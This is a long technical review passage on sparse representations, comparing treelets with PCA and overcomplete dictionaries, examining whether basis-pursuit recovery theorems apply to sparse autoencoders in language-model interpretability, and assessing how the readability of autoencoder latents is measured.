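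Other methods achieve similar growth without an orthonormal basis. In *Correlated variables in regression*, Bühlmann, Rütimann and colleagues (2012) also merge groups from the bottom up. They prove that, for normally distributed data with clearly enough separated groups, their method finds the correct groups if log p and the number of independent dimensions within each group are both small compared with n. In *Model Assisted Variable Clustering*, Bunea, Giraud and colleagues (2015) compare how two variables covary with all the others. They prove that no method can reliably recover the groups if the differences between them are smaller than about √(log p/n), and give an algorithm that reaches this limit. The logarithm therefore seems to come from grouping variables by how they covary, which doesn't seem to need orthogonality.

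The comparison with PCA also depends on the groups being distinct. Tuglus and van der Laan (2008) pointed out that gene-activity data often have a more complex correlation structure, for which treelets don't necessarily do better than PCA or clustering. Bickel and Ritov (2008) gave a case in which one factor affects all p variables, but so weakly that any two have a correlation of about 1/p, or 0.001 with 1,000 variables. Summing all the variables would still reveal the factor, but treelets can't find it because no pair's correlation stands out. In a few simulations with somewhat stronger effects, they found a range in which PCA did better than treelets. When the effects were stronger still, treelets worked "surprisingly well".

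### Predicting from the groups

Lee and colleagues tested treelets on the task of telling advertisements from other images on web pages. The data described 3,279 images with 1,555 yes-or-no variables. Many variables were exact copies or opposites of others, and removing these left 760. The researchers then used two standard classifiers. Linear discriminant analysis separates the classes with a weighted sum of the variables, and nearest neighbour copies the label of the most similar training image. The error rates are averages over 25 random splits of the data, each with 179 test images:

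| Classifier | 1,555 variables | 760 variables | Treelet sums |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear discriminant analysis | 5.5% | 5.1% | 4.5% |
| Nearest neighbour | 4.0% | 4.0% | 3.7% |

The gains over the 760 variables are small, about one image per test set for the first classifier and half an image for the second. The classifiers used only the sums, and Lee and colleagues didn't try plain averages of the same groups. The experiment therefore gives some evidence that grouping helps, but not that orthogonality does.

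A simulation with 100 observations of 2,000 variables, most of them noise, shows how grouping can help. The outcome depended on a hidden factor that affected variables 1 to 50, while an independent second factor affected variables 11 to 100. Variables 51 to 100 were uncorrelated with the outcome, but they helped to predict it because they showed how much of variables 11 to 50 was due to the second factor. Selecting variables by their correlation with the outcome discards them, but treelets keep them because the grouping doesn't use the outcome. With partial least squares, a regression method, the mean squared error was 0.17 using all the variables, 0.09 using selected variables, 0.035 using treelet features and 0.030 using the true factors' directions.

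### Averages at every node

Tibshirani (2008) asked what advantage treelets have over a simpler method. An analyst could build an ordinary cluster tree, average the variables under each node, and keep all the averages along with the original variables. That gives 2p − 1 predictors for p variables. Tibshirani compared the choice between treelets and this method to the choice between wavelets and basis pursuit, and noted that the lasso can predict very well from an overcomplete set.

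In the three-variable example, the method gives five predictors: x₁, x₂, x₃, the average of the first two and the average of all three. The first two variables and their average have the same directions as the atoms a, b and u from the earlier basis pursuit example. The averages of larger groups overlap more. If a group of nine variables is contained in a group of ten, the unit vectors for their averages have an inner product of √(9/10), or about 0.95.

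Hastie, Tibshirani and colleagues (2001) had already used such averages to analyse gene activity in *Supervised harvesting of expression trees*. Their method, tree harvesting, starts with all 2p − 1 averages as candidates and adds terms to a model one at a time. To favour large groups, it chooses the largest group whose score is within a set percentage of the best, such as 10%. In a lymphoma study, the first term it chose was the average of eight genes. This rule partly settles which of several overlapping averages to report, but the answer depends on the percentage.

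The lasso has a similar difficulty. Bühlmann and colleagues note that it tends to select only one variable from a highly correlated group, even if several of them matter. If the candidates include the average of nine genes and the average of ten, small changes in the data may determine which one the lasso selects, though the predictions could be nearly the same either way.

Bickel and Ritov also asked why Lee and colleagues used the treelets from only one stage of merging when modern regression methods could choose from all of them. Each merge creates two new vectors, so the full set for p variables has 3p − 2 vectors. Lee and colleagues conceded that an overcomplete dictionary of treelets could be used for prediction, but said that treelets also give a coordinate system for the data, which an overcomplete dictionary would not.

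They also objected that simple averaging can give equivalent variables unequal weights, depending on the order of the merges. This happens if every merge weights its two branches equally. For example, if four equivalent variables join one at a time, their final weights are 0.35, 0.35, 0.5 and 0.71. Treelets avoid this by adjusting the angle at each merge, but directly averaging all the variables under a node also avoids it, because they then get equal weight in any order.

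Researchers still use trees without orthogonality. In *A Tree-based Dictionary Learning Framework*, Budinich and Plonka (2020) cluster image patches into a tree, use the differences between neighbouring clusters' averages as atoms, and then find sparse descriptions by orthogonal matching pursuit. *Nonparametric Regression via Tree-Guided Feature Aggregation* (2026) uses every original variable and the sum at every node as predictors, and allows for only some of them to matter.

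### The four claimed advantages

In their rejoinder, Lee and colleagues listed four advantages of an orthonormal basis over an overcomplete one:

- It is easy to interpret and simple to compute with.
- Adding or omitting a variable doesn't change the fit of the others.
- Its theory is much simpler.
- Its coefficients sometimes show how many dimensions the data effectively have and which coordinates are important.

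The second claim is a theorem if the aim is to describe an observation as a sum of basis vectors, because each coefficient is an inner product that doesn't depend on which other vectors are included. But in regression, where the coefficients serve as predictors of some outcome, their weights are independent only if the coefficients are uncorrelated across observations. Tibshirani remarked that treelet coefficients don't appear to be uncorrelated. If x₂ and x₃ have a correlation of 0.3, as before, and the outcome is d₁ + d₂, a regression on d₁ and d₂ gives d₁ a weight of 1, but a regression on d₁ alone gives it a weight of 1.67.

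Adding a column to the original table can also change the basis. If a fourth variable has a correlation of 0.9 with x₁, the first merge joins those two and d₁ is no longer in the basis. The theorem therefore applies only once the basis is fixed.

The coefficients are simple to compute, but the claim about interpretation is a judgement. PCA also gives an orthonormal basis, and Lee and colleagues say its vectors are difficult to interpret because each combines all the variables, so orthogonality can't be enough. Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2008) attribute the interpretability of treelets to sparsity, meaning that few variables enter each basis vector. In basis pursuit, sparsity instead means that few atoms enter each description. The average at a node of a cluster tree is as sparse as a treelet sum over the same variables, and arguably easier to explain than a difference such as d₂. The treelet's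 advantage is that its coefficient can be read without knowing the others. Lee and colleagues didn't test which of these advantages matters more to people.

Meinshausen and Bühlmann also warned that very sparse results can change completely when the analysis is repeated on new data. But biologists are unlikely ever to validate a group of more than 20 genes by experiment. Cutting the tree lower makes the groups smaller but can make them less stable.

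The third claim is also a judgement. It was reasonable in 2008, when there were few theoretical results on hierarchical clustering, but later proofs by Bühlmann and colleagues and by Bunea and colleagues have weakened it.

Part of the fourth claim is a theorem. In the block model, if the correlations between factors are below the limit, a full treelet decomposition has p − K coefficients that contain only noise. The other K reflect the structure of the groups, so an analyst can estimate the number of groups by counting the large coefficients. This isn't guaranteed for other data, and a coordinate with small variance can still be important. In the three-variable example, d₁ has only 7% of the total variance, but it is the coordinate to keep if the outcome depends on the difference between x₁ and x₂. Lee and colleagues answered a similar objection about low-variance genes by noting that treelets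 store the differences, so a later regression can use them.

### One description, several possible bases

An orthonormal basis gives each observation a single description, but the data may not determine a single basis. Bickel and Ritov noted that the treelet basis isn't unique if two pairs of variables tie for the highest correlation. For example, suppose x₂ has a correlation of 0.8 with both x₁ and x₃, and x₁ and x₃ have a correlation of 0.5. The algorithm can start by storing the difference between x₁ and x₂ or between x₂ and x₃, and the choice affects the whole basis. If the correlations are nearly tied, sampling noise can determine which difference is stored first.

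Lee and colleagues replied that using covariances instead of correlations makes the result unique, apart from swaps between statistically equivalent variables, though they thought correlations were better for most applications. They called the lack of uniqueness "disquieting" but argued that treelets could still be useful for exploring data. In their paper, they suggested repeating the analysis on random resamples of the observations. When they did this for a simulation with 100 observations and 500 variables, the two treelets with the highest variance were fairly stable, but the lower-variance ones combined variables in a different order from run to run.

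Bickel and Ritov also objected that correlations can't always reveal how the data arose. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, factor u₁ affects the first four of ten variables, u₂ the next four, and u₃ the last two, where u₃ = −0.3u₁ + 0.925u₂. With 1,000 observations, treelets recover these three groups, while PCA mixes them. But substituting the formula for u₃ gives exactly the same data from only two factors, each of which also affects the last two variables. Treelets produce three separate groups because the method groups highly correlated variables. Basis pursuit similarly favors representations with a small L1 sum, which also needn't match the causes.

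Meinshausen and Bühlmann asked whether clustering the variables first and then applying PCA to each cluster would give much the same result as treelets. In the original three-variable example, it gives exactly the same sums. If the correlation between x₂ and x₃ is 0.3, the weights in the final sum are 0.65, 0.69 and 0.31, compared with 0.67, 0.67 and 0.30 for the treelet. But the sums for nested clusters aren't orthogonal, so keeping all of them produces another overcomplete dictionary. Lee and colleagues hadn't completed a comparison, and Meinshausen and Bühlmann couldn't get the software to run one.

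### Variables with known meanings

Readers of the treelets paper knew what each original variable measured, which was the light passing through tissue at a given wavelength, the activity of a gene, or a property of an image on a web page. If a basis vector combines only a few such variables, its list of weights largely explains it. Researchers in other fields have the same advantage. *Patterns in metabolite profile are associated with risk of more aggressive prostate cancer* applies treelets to named substances in blood, and notes that setting the weights of irrelevant ones to zero makes the patterns easier to interpret. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2021), in *A review of statistical methods for dietary pattern analysis*, report that PCA patterns are hard to interpret because each one combines all the food groups.

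The coordinates of a language model's activations have no such labels. A treelet could show that three neurons tend to vary together, but if the neurons are polysemantic, a reader would learn little from a list of them about what the group represents. The reader would still have to look at the passages where the treelet's coefficient is high, as with a latent in a sparse autoencoder.

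## Which results about basis pursuit carry over to sparse autoencoders?

The mathematics of sparse descriptions applies to sparse autoencoders (SAEs), but the main guarantee for basis pursuit mostly doesn't. That guarantee requires a fixed dictionary, few active atoms and a separate optimisation for every signal. SAEs learn their dictionaries, usually have more active latents than the guarantee allows, and compute the coefficients in one pass. Researchers have proved other results for SAEs, mostly under assumptions that are hard to check in a language model.

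### The recovery theorem

Suppose a dictionary has coherence μ, and an exact description of a signal has fewer than

½(1 + 1/μ)

non-zero coefficients. Donoho and Elad proved that every other description uses more atoms, and that basis pursuit finds this one. Bruckstein, Donoho and Elad (2009), in *From Sparse Solutions of Systems of Equations to Sparse Modeling of Signals*, give a proof and show that orthogonal matching pursuit succeeds under the same condition.

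Whether a signal's description is unique depends on how many atoms are needed for a weighted sum to equal zero. If a signal had two different descriptions with k atoms each, their difference would be a weighted sum of at most 2k atoms that equals zero. Suppose a weighted sum of p atoms is zero, and let c be the largest coefficient in absolute value. The inner product of the sum with that coefficient's atom is c plus contributions from the other p − 1 atoms, each at most μ|c| in absolute value. These can cancel c only if (p − 1)μ is at least 1, so p must be at least 1 + 1/μ. If 2k is less than 1 + 1/μ, the signal therefore can't have two different descriptions with k atoms each.

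Minimizing the L1 sum works for a similar reason. Subtracting the sparse description from any other exact description gives a set of coefficients whose weighted atoms sum to zero. Each coefficient makes up at most μ/(1 + μ) of the set's L1 sum, so those on the k active atoms together make up less than half. Switching to the other description can lower the L1 sum only through those k atoms, and the other atoms increase it by more than that.

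In the dictionary of a, b and u, the coherence is 0.71 and the limit is 1.2, so the theorem covers only one-atom descriptions. It applies to (1, 1), which is 1.41u, but not to (1, 0.2), which equals both a + 0.2b and 0.8a + 0.28u. For spikes and sinusoids of 1,024 samples, the coherence is 1/32 and the theorem covers up to 16 atoms. A stronger version for dictionaries made of two orthonormal bases covers up to 29.

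### How many active latents the theorem covers

The Welch bound limits how low coherence can go. To derive it, put the inner products between all m atoms into a matrix. The diagonal entries are 1, so the eigenvalues add up to m. In n dimensions at most n of them are non-zero, so their squares add up to at least m²/n. The sum of the squared eigenvalues equals the sum of all the squared entries. Subtracting the m diagonal ones leaves at least m(m − n)/n, spread over m(m − 1) entries, and their average is therefore at least

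(m − n)/(n(m − 1))

The largest squared inner product can't be below the average squared inner product, so coherence is at least the square root of that average. *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) applies Welch bounds to the feature directions of language models.

For 65,536 atoms in 2,304 dimensions, the bound is 0.0205. The theorem therefore covers at most 24 active atoms, since (1 + 1/0.0205)/2 = 24.9. The SAEs of this size in *OrtSAE* averaged 25 to 130 active atoms. Shrinking the dictionary to twice as many atoms as dimensions would raise the limit only to 34.

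These are best cases, in which every pair of atoms overlaps equally. With 65,536 random directions there are over two billion pairs, and by a rough calculation the largest inner product among them is about 0.13. The theorem would then cover at most four active atoms.

Trained dictionaries can have even higher coherence. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) cite evidence that SAEs often learn pairs of nearly opposite directions. Basis pursuit needs only one atom for both directions because it allows negative coefficients, but ReLU and TopK SAEs usually allow only positive ones. The absolute inner product of such a pair is near 1, so the theorem covers almost no cases. This problem is partly an artefact, since an analyst could merge an exactly opposite pair into one atom with a signed coefficient.

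SAEs also reconstruct activations only approximately. Donoho and colleagues proved a version of the theorem for noisy signals, in which the limit for the L1 method is half as large, or 12 atoms in the best case here. If the noise has length at most δ and k atoms are active, the error in the coefficients is at most

2δ/√(1 − μ(4k − 1))

With a coherence of 0.0205, that is 2.6 times the noise for five active atoms and about 10 times for twelve.

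### Why the limit is pessimistic

The theorem has to hold for every choice of active atoms and coefficients, including those where all the overlaps add up in the same direction. Usually the overlaps partly cancel. If 70 random atoms are active at strength 1 in 2,304 dimensions, each has an inner product of magnitude about 1/48 with a given inactive atom. If all these inner products had the same sign, they would total 1.46, more than the coefficient of an active atom. With random signs, the total is typically about 0.17.

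Bruckstein and colleagues tested this with 200 random atoms in 100 dimensions. The coherence was 0.42, so the theorem covered only one active atom. In 100 trials for each number of active atoms, basis pursuit and orthogonal matching pursuit both recovered the sparsest description with up to 26 active. For large random dictionaries with many more atoms than dimensions, they report that basis pursuit typically succeeds below about

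n/(2 log(m/n))

active atoms and typically fails above it. For 65,536 atoms in 2,304 dimensions, this is about 340.

The same calculations apply to other SAEs. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) used GPT-2 Small, and Nelson and colleagues used Pythia-160M. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used Gemma-2-2B and artificial data with known features.

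| SAE | Dimensions | Atoms | Most the theorem can cover | Rough typical limit for random atoms | Active atoms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *OrtSAE*, Gemma-2-2B | 2,304 | 65,536 | 24 | 340 | 25–130 |
| Korznikov and colleagues, Gemma-2-2B | 2,304 | 73,728 | 24 | 330 | 80–320 |
| Nelson and colleagues, Pythia-160M | 768 | 4,096 | 15 | 230 | 40 |
| O'Neill and colleagues, GPT-2 Small | 768 | 16,896 | 14 | 120 | 36 |
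| Korznikov and colleagues, artificial data | 100 | 3,200 | 5 | 14 | 20 |

All the SAEs trained on language models have more active features than the guaranteed limit and fewer than the typical limit. Being below the typical limit is encouraging, but that limit assumes random atoms, active in random combinations. Related features may have directions that overlap more than random ones, and they often occur together.

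Recovery can get worse near the guaranteed limit when atoms overlap heavily. *Mechanistic Interpretability with Sparse Autoencoder Neural Operators* (2025) tests an SAE variant on signals built from ten known waveforms that can appear at different positions. Different waveforms had a coherence of 0.31, which gives a limit of 2.1 active atoms, while shifted copies of the same waveform had a coherence of 0.98. With an average of less than one active atom per stretch of signal, the learned waveforms had average cosine similarities of 0.82 to 0.94 with the true ones. With about five active atoms, the similarity fell to 0.56.

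Coherence also depends only on the pair of atoms that overlap most. Tropp (2004), in *Greed is Good*, introduced a finer measure called cumulative coherence, the largest total overlap between one atom and any k others. Both basis pursuit and orthogonal matching pursuit succeed if the totals for k and k − 1 atoms add up to less than 1. If every pair overlaps equally, this condition is the same as the one based on coherence. But suppose one pair has an inner product of 0.4 and all others have 0.01. The coherence condition then guarantees recovery of only one active atom, while the cumulative condition guarantees recovery of up to 11. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proposes an SAE whose decoder has enough built-in structure to prove a condition of this kind. The proof assumes noiseless activations decoded with orthogonal matching pursuit, so it doesn't show that the SAE's own encoder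 would find the same latents.

### One pass instead of an optimisation

Even with the right dictionary, a standard SAE encoder can't always find the coefficients that basis pursuit would. The dictionary of a, b and u shows why. For a vector (x₁, x₂) with no negative entries, basis pursuit gives these coefficients:

- a: max(x₁ − x₂, 0)
- b: max(x₂ − x₁, 0)
- u: 1.41 × min(x₁, x₂)

A ReLU encoder can compute the coefficients of a and b exactly, since each is a weighted sum of the entries with negative values set to zero. It can't compute the coefficient of u, because that coefficient depends on whichever of x₁ and x₂ is smaller, and the encoder has only one weighted sum for each latent. TopK and JumpReLU don't help, because they either keep that sum unchanged or set it to zero.

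A second step would solve the problem, because the smaller of x₁ and x₂ equals x₁ minus the coefficient of a. The encoder could find that coefficient first and then work out u from what remains. Matching pursuit and repeated soft thresholding both use earlier results this way.

O'Neill and colleagues proved a general version. Suppose there are more features than dimensions, and up to K features are active at once, where K is at least 2. An encoder with one matrix multiplication and one nonlinear function can't recover every such combination, even when an optimiser could. They call this shortfall the amortisation gap. "Amortisation" here means optimising once, during training, instead of separately for every input.

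The theorem shows that the gap exists, but not how large it is. It also concerns all possible combinations of K features, so an encoder might still do well on the ones that actually occur. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) notes that closing the gap requires both an expressive enough encoder and good enough training.

To measure the gap, O'Neill and colleagues generated data in eight dimensions from 16 features, three of them active at a time. They scored each method by the correlation between its coefficients and the true ones. When they supplied the true dictionary, an encoder with an extra layer scored nearly 10% higher than the SAE. Starting from the SAE's coefficients and optimising them for each input scored highest.

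The results changed when the methods also had to learn the dictionary. Optimising the coefficients at inference with the SAE's learned dictionary gave about the same score as the SAE itself. Sparse coding, which alternates between optimising the coefficients and updating the dictionary, scored over 10% higher. Better inference seems to help most when it is also used to learn the dictionary, or when the dictionary is already good. O'Neill and colleagues found a larger gap at a scale closer to that of real SAEs, with 1,000 features, 200 dimensions and 20 active features.

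Nelson and colleagues separated the dictionary from the encoder in a different way. They generated data from 4,096 random directions in 768 dimensions, with 40 active per sample, and trained SAEs that allow negative coefficients. They then matched the latents of two SAEs trained separately on the same data and divided the number active in both by the number active in either. This ratio averaged 0.49 with the one-pass encoders. Replacing the encoders with orthogonal matching pursuit, while keeping the learned dictionaries, raised it to 0.91, so much of the disagreement came from the encoders. A five-step encoder, trained with a penalty on overlapping atoms, reached 0.997.

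The five-step encoder didn't bring the same benefit on Pythia-160M. Separately trained SAEs with this encoder agreed with each other less than those with one-pass encoders, although it gave the lowest reconstruction error of the four designs tested. Nelson and colleagues suspect that the five-step encoder is harder to train.

An SAE can also use several steps by running matching pursuit. Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* that one-pass recovery is guaranteed in theory only if coherence is low. On images of handwritten digits, their matching-pursuit SAE reconstructed better than four one-pass designs at the same sparsity. It also kept improving as the dictionary grew, while the others levelled off. The atoms in its dictionary overlapped more overall, but those active together overlapped less. *From Flat to Hierarchical* found the same pattern on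 language-model activations. Overlap across a whole dictionary can therefore be a poor guide to overlap among the atoms used for a single input, which is what affects the coefficients.

Bricken and colleagues worried that a stronger encoder might find features that the language model doesn't use. O'Neill and colleagues addressed a related concern, that such features might be harder to interpret. They trained three methods on GPT-2 Small, then had a language model label 500 latents from each and score the labels. The median F1 score, which penalizes both missed cases and false alarms, was 0.83 for the encoder with an extra layer and about 0.6 for both the standard SAE and sparse coding.

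A stronger encoder therefore doesn't have to make latents harder to explain. The sparse coding result shows that better inference doesn't always make them easier to explain, although O'Neill and colleagues thought they had trained the sparse coding model poorly. Their standard SAE used ReLU and an L1 penalty, so the comparison may not apply to TopK SAEs. The scores also don't show whether GPT-2 uses the features.

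### Dropping the L1 penalty

Exact basis pursuit doesn't shrink coefficients, because they have to reproduce the whole signal. Shrinkage appears when a method trades accuracy for a smaller L1 sum. Suppose an activation contains one feature at strength s, and an SAE with an L1 penalty has learned exactly the right direction for it. The SAE's loss is lowest at a coefficient of s − λ/2, or at zero if that is negative, as in soft thresholding. The reduction is λ/2 rather than λ because this loss doesn't halve the squared error. The coefficients therefore understate every feature, and weak features lose a larger fraction of their strength. With λ = 0.4, a feature at strength 1 gets a coefficient of 0.8, one at strength 0.4 gets 0.2, and one at strength 0.2 gets zero.

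One remedy is to use the L1 penalty only to select atoms, then refit their coefficients by least squares. Another is to drop the penalty entirely, as TopK SAEs and Gemma Scope's JumpReLU SAEs do. Nelson and colleagues describe TopK as the most popular choice in current SAEs.

Part of the recovery theorem still applies to TopK autoencoders, which limit the number of active atoms instead of penalising the L1 sum. An exact description with few enough active atoms is the sparsest one in its dictionary, whatever method found it. But the theorem's guarantee that minimising the L1 sum will find that description doesn't apply to TopK. Minimising an L1 sum over a fixed dictionary is a convex problem, so an optimiser can't get stuck in a solution that is only locally best. Limiting the number of active atoms makes the problem non-convex. SAE training was already non-convex, because it adjusts the dictionary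 and the coefficients together, so dropping the L1 penalty may lose little in practice.

### When the data determine the dictionary

The recovery theorem is about finding coefficients in a given dictionary. If an SAE has learned the wrong directions, even the sparsest description in its dictionary may have little to do with the model's features. Shi and colleagues similarly argue that the extra latents in a large dictionary provide more candidate directions but aren't evidence that the language model uses them.

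A dictionary is identifiable if the data determine it, apart from the order and signs of its atoms. This requires variety in the data. If two features always occur together at equal strength, the activations are the same as those produced by a single feature in the direction of their sum. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) notes that even without noise, identifying the true dictionary requires strong structural assumptions.

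Nelson and colleagues study the weaker question of whether two SAEs trained on the same data must agree. They prove that two SAEs can share a dictionary and still encode the same input differently. With the earlier atoms a, b and u, for example, one encoder could describe (1, 0.2) as a + 0.2b and another as 0.8a + 0.28u. Both descriptions are exact and use two atoms, but someone reading the latents would get different accounts of what is present.

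Their positive result relies on a form of the restricted isometry property, a condition that Candès and Tao introduced for sparse recovery. For coefficients z and a dictionary D, the condition is

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

An orthonormal basis satisfies the restricted isometry property with δ = 0. In an overcomplete dictionary, the property can hold only for small groups of atoms, and it means that the atoms in each group are nearly orthogonal to one another. Bruckstein and colleagues cite a proof that basis pursuit recovers every description with k atoms if the property holds with δ = 0.41 for all groups of 2k atoms. A large dictionary has far too many such groups to check, so Nelson and colleagues require the property only for atoms that are active in at least one of two activations from the data.

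Two SAEs have nearly the same dictionaries and coefficients if both satisfy this condition and reconstruct well, and if the features occur in varied enough combinations and strengths. The differences shrink to zero as the reconstruction error does. But on Pythia-160M, the errors were 0.15 to 0.18 for activations scaled to length one, so the theorem doesn't guarantee close agreement there. Two SAEs could also agree without either correctly describing the language model.

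Other theorems do concern the true features but assume more about them. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves full recovery in the limit where almost every activation contains at most one feature, provided that no two feature directions have a positive inner product. The opposite pairs that Elhage and colleagues observed in their toy networks meet this second condition, but their pentagon does not. At most 2n directions in n dimensions can meet it, or 4,608 for Gemma-2-2B, so the theorem can't explain how an SAE with 65,536 latents could recover that many separate features.

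*Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) proves that a training method that adapts the latents' biases recovers all the features if the activations follow a particular statistical model, which allows more features than dimensions. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) studies what the best dictionary looks like for data that don't fit such a model, but it leaves out the effects of the SAE's encoder.

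### A test with known features

Korznikov and colleagues tested how well SAEs recover a known dictionary. They drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and made each activation a sum of about 20 of them, with positive coefficients. They trained four kinds of SAE on these activations, each with 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active at a time. They then compared every true direction with the closest learned one.

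The recovery theorem could apply to at most five active atoms in a dictionary of this size. With random directions, the limit would probably be one, because the closest pair of atoms has an inner product of about 0.5. Yet the TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of the features when all of them were equally common.

Twenty active features is also above the rough typical limit of 14 for basis pursuit, but that limit applies to finding the exact coefficients of a single signal. Korznikov and colleagues scored the directions, which an SAE learns from many activations. Training may find a direction even if the SAE gets some of the coefficients wrong for every activation.

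The other three designs, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka (which uses nested dictionaries), recovered almost none of the equally common features. BatchTopK found only three with a cosine similarity above 0.8. The three SAEs still explained about 67% of the variance in the activations, so a low reconstruction error didn't ensure that they learned the right dictionary. TopK's success shows that the data contained enough information to find the features, so the other SAEs must have failed because of their design or training.

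In a more realistic version, some features were thousands of times more common than others. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three designs recovered 7 to 9%, while all four explained about 71% of the variance. The SAEs recovered mainly the most common features. Given the frequencies Korznikov and colleagues used, the most common 9% of features account for nearly 60% of all the times a feature is active, and the most common 43% account for about 99%. Missing the rest adds little to the reconstruction error, but a rare feature could be what someone inspecting a language model wants to find.

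TopK's advantage in recovering features may not extend to language models. TopK also performed best on SynthSAEBench, whose artificial features are correlated. With 100 active latents, its average cosine similarity to the true features was 0.83, compared with 0.50 or less for the other designs. But on Gemma-2-2B, where the true features are unknown, SAEs with partly random components scored nearly as well as trained TopK SAEs on standard tests. Korznikov and colleagues concluded that TopK's lead in their own experiment was an artefact of the simplified data.

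## Are overcomplete features easier to read than orthogonal ones?

Latents from sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are usually easier to label than neurons or principal components, but having more latents than dimensions doesn't seem to be the main reason. Dictionaries with fewer latents than dimensions have scored about as well, and a method that finds at most one direction per dimension is competitive with SAEs on some tests. The scores are also a weak guide, because SAEs with partly random weights do nearly as well as fully trained ones.

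### Measuring readability

A latent is readable if a description of when it is active also holds for new text. Most comparisons test this with automated interpretability scores, for which language models both write the description and make the predictions. Cunningham and colleagues used a procedure that OpenAI researchers had introduced earlier in 2023:

1. Run the model on 50,000 fragments of web text, each 64 tokens long, and record the latent's coefficient on every token, rescaled to whole numbers from 0 to 10.
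2. Give GPT-4 five of the 20 fragments with the highest coefficients, and ask it to explain when the latent is active.
3. Give the explanation to GPT-3.5, and ask it to predict the coefficient on every token of ten more fragments, five with high coefficients and five random ones.
4. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and actual coefficients. This is the score.

A latent described as responding to the letter W and words beginning with it scored 0.55. Another, described as "actions performed by a subject or object", scored −0.11, so its description was useless.

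Korznikov and colleagues used a yes-or-no test. GPT-4o-mini wrote a description of a latent from up to 15 passages where it was most active. A second copy of the model then read 100 passages, half of which activated the latent, and used the description to predict which ones did. The score is the share of correct answers, so guessing gives about 0.5.

A description can score well on this test even if it misses many activating passages or is too broad. One that fits only 40 of the 50 activating passages still scores 0.90 if it fits none of the other 50. Those other passages are random, so they rarely include text that is close to the latent's topic but doesn't activate it. Suppose a latent is active on Byzantine art but not on Byzantine emperors, and its label is "Byzantine Empire". Random web text rarely mentions either, so the label would score close to 1 even though it is too broad.

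Automated scores also seem to favour patterns that a single word or phrase reveals. Liu and Han (2026), in *ICA Lens*, measured how much text it takes to activate a direction. Directions with rare, extreme values tended to need less text, with rank correlations of −0.41 to −0.50 in three language models. Cunningham and colleagues had found that latents with such values tend to score slightly higher. A latent that follows a topic over several paragraphs may be just as meaningful, but it is harder to recognise from short excerpts.

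### Studies with human readers

Studies with human readers are small, and few compare different kinds of dictionary. In a blinded study in *Jumping Ahead* (2024), five people rated latents from JumpReLU, TopK and Gated SAEs. They saw passages from the whole range of each latent's activity, not just the strongest examples, and gave the three designs similar ratings. For *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), two of the authors inspected 30 latents from each SAE and judged whether each latent had a clear explanation. They warned that this relied heavily on subjective judgement and expected some of their verdicts to be wrong.

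*Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), which first appeared in 2024, compares 50 SAE latents with 50 neurons from Claude 3 Sonnet and finds the neurons much harder to interpret because they typically responded to several unrelated contexts. An automated test of 100 latents and 100 neurons gave the same result. However, the neurons were units inside the model's layers, while the SAE described the activations that pass between layers, so the two sets didn't describe the same vectors.

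Other studies use people to check the automated scores. In *C²R* (2026), three people repeated the language model's task for 30 latents, making 450 predictions each. Their answers matched GPT-5-mini's 97.3% of the time, but the correlation between the human and automated scores was only 0.74. If most latents score about the same, a few disagreements can change their order. Automated scores may therefore be reliable for telling readable latents from unreadable ones, but less reliable for ranking two good dictionaries.

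In *From Input to Output* (2026), two researchers rated the plausibility of explanations for 40 latents. They agreed with each other on whether an explanation passed in 37 cases. One agreed with the automated verdict in 38 cases and the other in 37. Both had experience with SAEs, so people without it might judge differently. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) instead recruited 16 students with no specialist knowledge. Each spent about two hours judging whether SAE latents and neurons were interpretable, answering "yes", "maybe" or "no".

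Larger studies would be time-consuming. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), 21 people took an average of 25 minutes to work through two latents from a vision model. At that rate, one person would need nearly 14,000 hours to work through an SAE with 65,536 latents.

No participants in these studies compared SAE latents with principal components or any other orthonormal basis fitted to the data. The evidence for that comparison comes from automated tests.

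### The 2023 comparison

Cunningham and colleagues compared SAE latents with the activation's own coordinates, random directions, principal components and independent components. They scored 150 of each for interpretability at every layer of a small language model. The SAE had twice as many latents as the activation had dimensions. In the early layers, the latents scored far higher than any alternative. By layer 4 they were about level with independent components, and in the final layer they had almost no lead. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that later features may be more complex, or that people would understand them better from their effect on the model's output, which the scoring procedure ignores.

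SAEs with half as many latents as dimensions, too few to be overcomplete, scored about as well as larger ones. The advantage of SAEs over the coordinates and the principal components, which are both orthonormal bases, must therefore come from something other than overcompleteness, probably the sparsity of their coefficients.

A second experiment also points to sparsity. The model had to complete sentences such as "Alice gave a snack to", where context showed that the answer was Bob. Cunningham and colleagues copied coefficients from a version of the sentence with a different name into the original, and counted how many it took before the model's predictions changed to match. They needed fewer SAE latents than principal components, but this advantage disappeared when they trained the dictionary without an L1 penalty.

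Larger dictionaries are still useful because they reconstruct activations more accurately. If their individual latents are as readable as those in smaller dictionaries, people can read more of what an activation contains.

### Principal and independent components

PCA can produce features that are hard to read even when another orthogonal basis would do well, because the directions of greatest variance may have little to do with meaning. Suppose two independent features lie along (1, 0) and (0, 1) and vary equally. Every direction in the plane then has the same variance, so variance can't distinguish the true directions from a pair rotated by 45 degrees. An orthonormal basis would describe these features perfectly, but PCA might not find it.

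*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, argues that PCA's focus on variance misses information that matters only in some contexts, and that its orthogonal directions can't match all the real features because those features overlap. It reports that PCA did worse than SAEs at detecting concepts and steering a model's behaviour, but sometimes did better at locating where a model stores a piece of information.

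Independent component analysis (ICA) helps separate the two criticisms. A feature that is usually absent and occasionally strong has a distribution with a sharp peak at zero and long tails, while a mixture of many independent features has a distribution closer to a bell curve. ICA looks for directions whose coefficients are distributed least like a bell curve. It first whitens the data, rescaling them so the coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance, and then looks for the best rotation.

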